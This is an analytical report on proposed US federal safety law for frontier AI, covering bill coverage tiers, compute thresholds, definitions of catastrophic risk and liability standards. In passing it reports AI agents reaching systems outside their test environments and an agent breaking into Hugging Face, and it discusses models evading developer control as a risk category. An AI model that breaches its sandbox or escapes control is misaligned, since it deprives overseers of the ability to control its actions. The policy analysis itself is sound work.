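# Federal safety standards for frontier AI: what a US statute would cover, how it would be enforced, and the objections

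## Frontier AI rules in force and the bills before Congress

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, such as the large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawyers need a more precise test, and most of the bills in Congress base theirs on the amount of computation used in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model.

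As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute that sets safety standards for frontier models. It has an executive order, an accord between the White House and six companies, and whatever policies each company has written for itself. Several members of Congress want to add a statute. To see what a statute would change, it helps to ask who can change each kind of rule, whom it binds, and what happens to someone who breaks it.

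### Statutes, orders, commitments and company policies

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over the president's veto. Only Congress can repeal it, although a court can strike it down. It binds everyone who falls within its terms, including companies that lobbied against it and companies founded after it passed. Congress usually writes the penalties for violations into the text. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied an emergency order to restrict a dangerous model would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

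An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, whose officials answer to the president if they ignore it. It needs no vote, and any later president can revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. An order cannot create duties for private companies unless an existing statute gives the president that power, so it often contains nothing a company could violate.

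Voluntary commitments apply only to the companies that make them, and those companies can change or abandon them. A company that tells the public one thing and does another might face a deception claim under general consumer protection law, but that law does not set safety standards for frontier AI.

A company policy is weaker still. Most large developers have a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but management can change it at any time except where the frontier safety laws of California, New York or Illinois apply.

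### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defense of computer networks. In Section 3, which deals with frontier models, Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for early government access.

The testing process is a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides what level of skill makes a model a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so the order would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot easily check what the threshold is or whether the agency has set it sensibly.

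Under the access framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which need not be the date of public release. Participation is optional, and a developer that declines breaks no law. Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and under section 5(c) the order creates no right enforceable in court.

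The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), read the order as voluntary in form but noted that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. The government also has binding powers under older statutes, which the Commerce Department used in June to place export controls on two Anthropic models. It later lifted those controls. One of the new Senate bills would require federal approval before release, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach. If they are right, Congress is mainly choosing whether approval happens under published rules or through negotiation.

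The rules are certainly not published at present. By July 27 the White House had sent a draft of the framework to the leading developers for comment, according to press reports collected by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but no draft was public at the end of that month. On September 9 advocates were still asking Trump to release the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

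### The White House accord of September 29, 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models reached systems outside their test environments during testing. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI of every kind. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House's December list names SpaceX instead of xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

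Each company promised four layers of checks. It would run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team, then an outside auditor or evaluator, would verify that the controls work. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also said that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

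Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, and it originally had no deadlines. These were added on December 3, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

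Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits. The accord also lacks a common testing method and a government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard pointed out in *US AI accord*. A company could therefore meet every deadline with weak standards and an audit that has barely started.

Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, made a more basic complaint on October 8. He argued that promises of this kind face a "collective action problem" because a company that slows down for safety loses ground to one that does not, MeriTalk reported in *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A federal statute would partly address this problem by binding the competitor too, though it would do much less about competitors abroad.

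### The proposals in Congress

By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, as Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Far fewer proposals would place safety duties on frontier developers, and some of those are still outlines or discussion drafts, which have no legal standing and which sponsors release to collect comments. An introduced bill gets a number and goes to a committee, but most go no further. Bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce them.

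Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in September 2025. It would require developers who use more than a set amount of computation to submit their models to the Energy Department before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The main effort in the House has gone through several versions. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It combined duties for large frontier developers with workforce, cybersecurity and research provisions. It would also have given a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Congress has not authorized CAISI (FedScoop,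 *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), so a future administration could dissolve it. The most disputed clause would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI replied that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

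A bill that broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, and none had reached the House floor by September 17. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates its introduction to July 23 and lists four further sponsors from both parties. The sponsors wanted "a uniform national standard", in the words of the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, but they now disagree on this point. Trahan's revision of November 19 would leave stricter state laws in force. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure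 and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do much of the work of building their successors. Trahan and Obernolte are still talking, but Obernolte has not signed on to the new version.

Two narrower bills appeared in the week of July 21, when OpenAI admitted that an agent running its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sen. Mark Warner's bill concerns testing, and a bill from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran concerns the ability to shut a system down. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu wants their bill passed before the current Congress ends.

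Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would go much further and ban "superintelligence" outright. Their bill was introduced in both chambers in September, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in the middle of that month.

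The strongest regulatory proposals, excluding bans, are the most recent. Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act, first outlined in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would place government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues rank it the strongest of the current texts but note that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Warner proposed a different "SAFE AI Act" in July as part of a broader policy framework. The table below covers the main proposals but omits several others. These include the Stop Rogue AI Act, announced by Rep. Josh Gottheimer and Rep. Mike Lawler, which according to WLRN would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to discover and control AI agents. The table also omits a bill that Rep. Ro Khanna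 reportedly plans to introduce, which Crowell & Moring describe as prohibiting models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place.

| Proposal | Sponsors and date | Central idea | Status, early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D); September 2025 | Mandatory Energy Department testing before release | Introduced in the Senate | Biometric Update |
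| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D); June 4, 2026 | One package for frontier safety, workforce, cybersecurity and research | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills | Saxena |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D); July 23, 2026 | Published safety frameworks, audits, licensed private assessors, emergency orders | Referred to two House committees | LegiScan |
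| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D); November 19, 2026 | Same structure, as a federal minimum that states may exceed | Put forward without Obernolte | Hashim and colleagues |
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner (D); July 21, 2026 | Testing framework before deployment; voluntary incident reports | Introduced in the Senate | Lau and colleagues |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D), Moran (R); July 23, 2026 | Developers keep a working means of shutdown; Homeland Security may order its use | In the House Homeland Security Committee | Broadband Breakfast |
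| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D); September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers | Crowell & Moring |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R); September 2026 | Revival of an earlier AI safety bill | Announced; not introduced as of mid-September | WLRN |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D); week of November 30, 2026 | Federal approval before release of an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate | Hashim and colleagues |
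| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D); outline November 19, 2026 | Binding federal standards, with government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft | Hashim and colleagues |

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

All of these proposals would be hard to enact. Democrats won both chambers in November and from January will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so a united Democratic caucus would still need four Republicans. President Trump could also veto a bill. In September he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", and he prefers that the industry police itself. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so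 Democrats would need roughly 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. AP, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), also found no consensus among supporters in Congress on the core ideas or on whether federal rules should displace state ones. Still, public concern is high, Republicans have co-sponsored several of the bills, and Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that the next Congress has "real dealmaking potential". But unless many more Republicans break with Trump, any frontier AI statute before 2029 will need his approval. Such a law would most likely draw on the audits and internal controls in the September accord, since Trump has already put his name to them, while licensing looks much less likely.

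## Which models and developers the law would cover

A company needs to know whether a safety law applies to it, preferably before it spends $100 million on a training run. Drafters have tried to define who is covered by training computation, revenue, spending or capability, and some people would regulate certain companies regardless of which models they build. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, foreign and voluntary rules, notes that US states and other countries still disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

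### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act covers developers based on computation, and how much they must do depends on money. The figures below come from the July text published by the U.S. House of Representatives. Trahan's November revision could change them, but Trahan had released only a summary by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

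| Tier | Test | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report when deploying a new or substantially changed frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework that the company must follow; yearly outside audit of compliance; registration and fees; regular reports on catastrophic risk from internal use |
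| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

A company must meet both money tests to move up a tier, and it keeps the duties of the tiers below. The amounts are lower than they look because they include affiliates and are three-year totals. A total of $5 billion averages about $1.7 billion a year, and $50 million averages about $17 million. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill that failed this year used the same computation threshold but put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year.

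The second and third tiers differ more than the table suggests. A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. Only a very large developer must hire someone to judge whether the framework is good enough. A large developer could therefore pass every audit by following a weak framework, as long as it met the minimum requirements the regulator would set. Emergency orders can apply to developers in all three tiers.

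Nobody has a good public count of the companies in each tier. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use in training, so outsiders estimate it. In early 2025 no known model had crossed 10^26 operations, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). In July 2026 Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, spoke of a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would help somewhat by requiring the regulator to publish a list of registered large developers. But companies in the bottom tier would not register, and the regulator might first hear of one when the company released a model or reported an incident.

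### Counting to 10^26

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the learned numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text or other data it trains on. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula includes only those parameters.

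Take a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters and 5 × 10^13 training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer trains a model using 6 × 10^25 operations. This is 60% of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the bill would not treat it as a frontier model. If the developer then spends another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well, the total comes to 1.1 × 10^26. The model is now over the threshold, because the bill counts later training too. A law that counted only the original run would still not cover it. The model would have exceeded the EU AI Act's threshold from the start. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the EU sets that threshold at 10^25 operations and attaches more extensive requirements to it.

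Counting later training answers an objection that was strong in early 2025, when developers had begun to use large amounts of reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that existing thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. Caputo (2025) raised a broader concern. Pretraining, the long first stage on broad data, needs resources that regulators can track and gives results they can roughly predict, so rules that depend on it become less effective if companies move to other methods. Developers still use pretraining, though. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security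 and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Since both stages are in use, it seems right to add them together.

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier state safety bill in 2024, he asked whether a law should look at cost and computation or at a system's actual risks. Looking only at actual risks is difficult because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that computation can be measured by fairly authoritative methods, estimated by developers in advance, and perhaps verified by the operators of computing facilities, but it advises against using computation alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise calls computation a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and recommends using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Missing a dangerous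 model at this stage is much worse than catching a harmless one, because the models the filter misses are not examined again.

### Thresholds in dollars

According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if the computing used to train it costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others would be covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

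The first test is close to the FRONTIER Act's. Suppose, for illustration, that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. But the two thresholds will diverge as computing gets cheaper, because the dollar threshold will allow more operations while the other stays at 10^26. If the price halves, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

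The earnings test is harder to defend. A system launched this year earned nothing last year, so it would be exempt when its developer knows least about how it behaves in public. A system that a company kept for its own use would be exempt for as long as the company did so. Even the Hugging Face breach might well have fallen outside the bill, because it involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

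### Thresholds that can only rise

Any fixed number of operations will go out of date. As chips get cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26, including some whose models are unremarkable by then, and the law will cover too much. Meanwhile, training methods improve, so developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability. If the number needed halved every year, a model as capable as one trained today with 10^26 operations would need only 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and the law would not cover it.

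The FRONTIER Act deals with only the first of these. It would let the regulator, a new under secretary of commerce, raise the computation, revenue and spending thresholds, and would require a review at least every two years. It gives no power to lower them. This fits poorly with the bill's own criterion that the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Greater efficiency is mostly a reason to lower the computation threshold, which the under secretary could not do.

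The restriction stops an appointed official from extending the law to smaller companies that Congress meant to exempt, and it lets companies below the threshold plan on staying exempt. But Congress would have to pass a new statute each time the threshold needed to come down, and it has not yet passed the first one. Letting the official lower the computation threshold, with notice and no further than a minimum Congress sets in advance, would keep most of the predictability.

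### Cases near the edge

A laboratory could raise billions from investors, spend $3 billion over three years and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, yet sell nothing. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because it would fail the revenue test. It would therefore need no safety framework, audit or registration, and if it never deployed the model, it would not have to publish a report on it either. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and could face an emergency order. Revenue tests are supposed to spare small firms, but a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI is not small, so it is hard to see what the revenue test adds to the spending test.

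Distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one, creates another gap. The small model might need a hundredth of the computation. The FRONTIER Act counts the computation in a model's original training run and later modifications, but the definition does not clearly include the computation used to train the large model or generate examples from it. A company that made both models is already a frontier developer, but its framework and public reports have to cover only frontier models, and the small one does not qualify. A different company that distilled the large model through ordinary paid access might have no obligations under the Act.

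The reverse problem arises when a start-up downloads an open-weight model above the compute threshold and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. Because the original training run counts toward the threshold, the result is arguably a frontier model. It is less clear whether the start-up is a frontier developer. The definition refers to an entity that has trained such a model using the required computing power, which suggests that the start-up is not one, but it does not say so explicitly.

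Computation at the time of use does not count toward the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also limits its measure to the training phase, while noting that other kinds of compute threshold are possible. The amount of computation used to answer a question is small compared with training. The model in the earlier example needs about 4 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so a billion tokens of reasoning about one hard problem would take 4 × 10^20 operations, or 1/250,000 of the threshold. Yet a developer may get much better results by letting a model work that long, or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. Lowering the training threshold would cover some of these models, but no training threshold can measure the improvement that comes from extra computation during use.

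Specialized biology models mostly fall outside the bill because they are not general-purpose. The bill would probably not cover a model trained only on genetic sequences, however much computation it used, even if it could help someone design a pathogen.

The bill is clearer about foreign companies. It applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and does not require a US headquarters. A Chinese developer that sells American customers access to its models would very likely fall under it. A developer that posts its weights online and has no staff, customers or assets in the United States might also fall under it, but the government would struggle to collect a fine.

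### Testing for capability

A law could define the models it covers directly by capability, since computation is only a proxy for it. The June executive order does this for hacking, using a classified benchmark. The superintelligence ban from Sanders and Casar covers a much broader range of capabilities. WLRN quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans, including by overthrowing the US government.

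Both halves of that definition would be hard for a developer to apply. Current models already beat nearly everyone at some cognitive tasks and do badly at others, and the first half doesn't specify how many tasks a system must match humans on. The second half depends on whether a system could overthrow a government, which no one can safely test in full. A vague definition might be tolerable if meeting it only meant filing a report, but this one would trigger a permanent ban, so companies would dispute its wording in court.

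Capability tests also come too late to trigger some duties. The legislative outline that Amodei published on November 30 calls for risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, according to Common Dreams. A duty that begins before training has to depend on something known beforehand, such as planned computation, past spending or the identity of the company, rather than on the finished model's test results or sales. The right coverage alone would not make a law strong. In October, Politico published an earlier draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized what the bill would do to the companies it covered, judging it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and saying that it would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous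 model.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that frontier AI statutes cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Part of the argument is that the model is becoming a poor unit to regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* cites research on continual learning, in which a developer keeps adjusting a model's weights after release. If that becomes normal, the total number of training operations would keep growing, and it would be unclear when a company has made a new model.

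A company-based rule would also handle several of the difficult cases above. It would cover a company's distilled models, as well as any model trained with modest compute that the company runs for a long time. Many of the duties in these bills, such as securing the network and supervising staff, already concern the whole company rather than a single model.

The main reply is that company size is a poor guide to who is doing dangerous work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that size tests may cover large firms from other industries that are only exploring AI, because measures like total revenue do not separate AI work from the rest of the business. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by counting AI development spending, although its definition is broad enough that a carmaker's work on self-driving software would probably count. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's charter proposal leaves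 the problem unsolved. It would require any AI company worth at least $1 billion to get approval from Congress to operate, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework never defines "AI company".

The other weakness of a rule limited to big companies is that it would miss a small team that used an unusually efficient training method to build a dangerous model without large revenue or spending. This is a good reason to keep a computation test, but not to make it the only test. Congress could cover any company that either trains a model above the computation threshold or spends more than, say, $1 billion on general-purpose AI over three years, and apply the company's framework to all of its general-purpose models. That would cover laboratories without revenue and the large developers' distilled models.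 It would still miss an inexpensive model from an unknown company that stayed under the threshold. To cover that case, the regulator would need the power to test a model and bring it under the law based on its capabilities.

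## Defining catastrophic risk and the required level of safety

Almost every duty in the FRONTIER Act depends on the phrase "catastrophic risk". A large developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risks, its regular reports to the Commerce Department concern them, and the department can issue an emergency order only when one is imminent. The Act would impose few duties on a company that knew its model would do serious harm of another kind.

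### The definition, phrase by phrase

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also either give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, commit a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

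The Act does not define "foreseeable". In negligence law, harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it, so a developer would gain little by refusing to look for dangerous capabilities. But a failure that surprised the whole field might not count as foreseeable.

"Material" has no numerical threshold either. When courts decide whether a company should have told its investors about a possible event, they weigh both its probability and its size. Under that approach, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths would probably be material, while the same chance of 60 deaths might not be. A court that took "material" to mean "fairly likely" would find neither risk material.

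A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without causing it. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is the main cause of the deaths, but a model that solved a problem the terrorist could not solve alone would probably have contributed materially. The definition covers the development, storage, use and deployment of a model, so it includes models that a company never releases.

Fifty-one serious injuries would meet the threshold even if no one died. Property includes intangible property, which probably covers destroyed data, but the Act excludes "the loss of value of equity". If an AI-run attack on a stock exchange destroyed $50 million of equipment and took $200 billion off share prices, only the $50 million would count. It is less clear whether lost income counts. A long power cut, for example, could cost businesses billions in sales while damaging very little property.

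The state laws already had the words "single incident", but *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), pointed out that the sponsors' June draft did not. The July bill added them but did not define "incident". Suppose a model releases a self-spreading program that does $100,000 of damage at each of 20,000 companies, or $2 billion in all. That is arguably one incident. But if copies of the same model broke into the same companies one at a time over a year, a court could easily count 20,000 incidents.

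### The three kinds of conduct and the exclusions

The weapons clause covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. A separate exclusion removes information that anyone can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a general-purpose AI model, so a developer cannot use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives out the same information. But the weapons clause refers only to help that is "not publicly available" and does not rule out other foundation models as public sources. A developer could argue that once one company has released a dangerous open-weight model, the same help from every other model no longer counts. If that argument succeeded, one careless release would lower the standard for the whole industry. Congress could prevent this by adding the exclusion's words about foundation models to the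 weapons clause.

The second clause covers only murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by deception. It leaves out arson, sabotage and negligent killing. These two clauses could miss a fairly ordinary kind of fatal machine accident, such as an AI system that runs a chemical plant misjudging a pressure warning and killing 60 workers. A human operator who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of murder, so the accident would fall outside the second clause. It would also fall outside the third clause unless the system had evaded someone's control.

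A model's evading control can count as a catastrophic risk even if no crime is involved, but only if the risk reaches 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A loss of control that does less damage is a "critical safety incident", which the developer would have to report even if nobody was hurt.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include most military and intelligence use. Finally, it excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

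### Gradual harms and many small incidents

The definition excludes job losses, emotional dependence on chatbots, a slow handover of decisions to AI systems, and election manipulation, however large they become. CSIS found that the European Union's rules for advanced models cover more risks, including large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure, and environmental harm. The US state bills in the same comparison use thresholds much like those in the FRONTIER Act, at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion.

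Anthropic's draft bill has an even shorter list. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk above the same 50-person or $1 billion threshold, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. That summary does not mention chemical or nuclear weapons.

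Congress has good reasons to keep the list short. Existing laws and regulators already cover fraud, defective products and unfair dismissal, and a new office with a handful of experts would do badly if Congress asked it to police all of AI's effects on society. Any administration that disliked what a chatbot told voters would also be tempted to misuse a power to restrict models for "manipulation".

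Leaving out many small incidents with one cause is harder to defend. If a model helped a thousand separate criminals kill ten people each, the definition would cover none of the 10,000 deaths, but it would cover a single attack that killed 51. Congress could write the definition to add together harms that arise from the same weakness in the same model within, say, twelve months.

Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition is still useful today because it concerns risk, and a break-in that caused very little damage can be evidence that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe.

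### Four ways to set the required level of safety

The proposals in Congress use four main ways to set how much of the risk a developer must remove, which a definition of harm does not settle.

The lightest option is to require each developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. CSIS found a duty to adopt and publish a framework in all nine of the laws, bills and voluntary schemes it compared. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's framework to cover nine topics, including the security of model weights and decisions about whether to deploy a model or use it internally. But the developer would choose the risk thresholds. It would also have 30 days after a significant change to its framework to publish a justification, so it could weaken a threshold and release a model before explaining why.

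This design turns promises into legal duties, which is an improvement on company policies that nobody can enforce. But it also penalizes candor, because a company that promises more has more to violate. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

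Congress could reduce this problem by letting a regulator set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to issue these requirements and would review them every year. Bullock, writing about the June draft, considered a similar power one of its main advantages over the state laws. The extent of the power in the July bill is unclear. The under secretary could surely require every framework to state when the company would stop a release. It is less certain that the under secretary could set the stopping point, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

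The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is close to this second design. It specifies in some detail how signatories must assess and reduce risk, but each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, and is one way for companies to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU AI Act.

A third approach is for the government to decide what a developer must achieve. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government-set safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a working means of shutdown. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) explains that the superintelligence ban from Sanders and Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety requirements and approve advanced models that the ban did not prohibit.

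States have considered this approach too. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, but the version the governor signed that December relies mainly on disclosure. California may now go further. On November 18, Gov. Newsom released recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

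Anthropic has supported two different designs this autumn. Its October draft relied on safety plans that companies would write themselves. The outline Amodei published on November 30 included mandatory safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

The last design is a duty of care, which obliges a developer to take reasonable precautions and usually leaves a court to decide afterwards whether it did. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

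B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would have prevented, and L is the size of the loss. If a $1 million filter would have removed a 1% chance of a $500 million disaster, the developer should have installed it, because 1% of $500 million is $5 million.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could also block some releases. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's bill has a duty of care too, but the Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes it as a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. As described, that duty would not cover people who aren't users, such as those killed in an epidemic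 that a chatbot helped someone else start.

A duty of care keeps up with the science without new legislation, because what counts as reasonable changes as developers learn more. Its weakness is that courts impose liability only after the harm is done. A court can order a company to pay for a bad accident, but no company could pay for millions of deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

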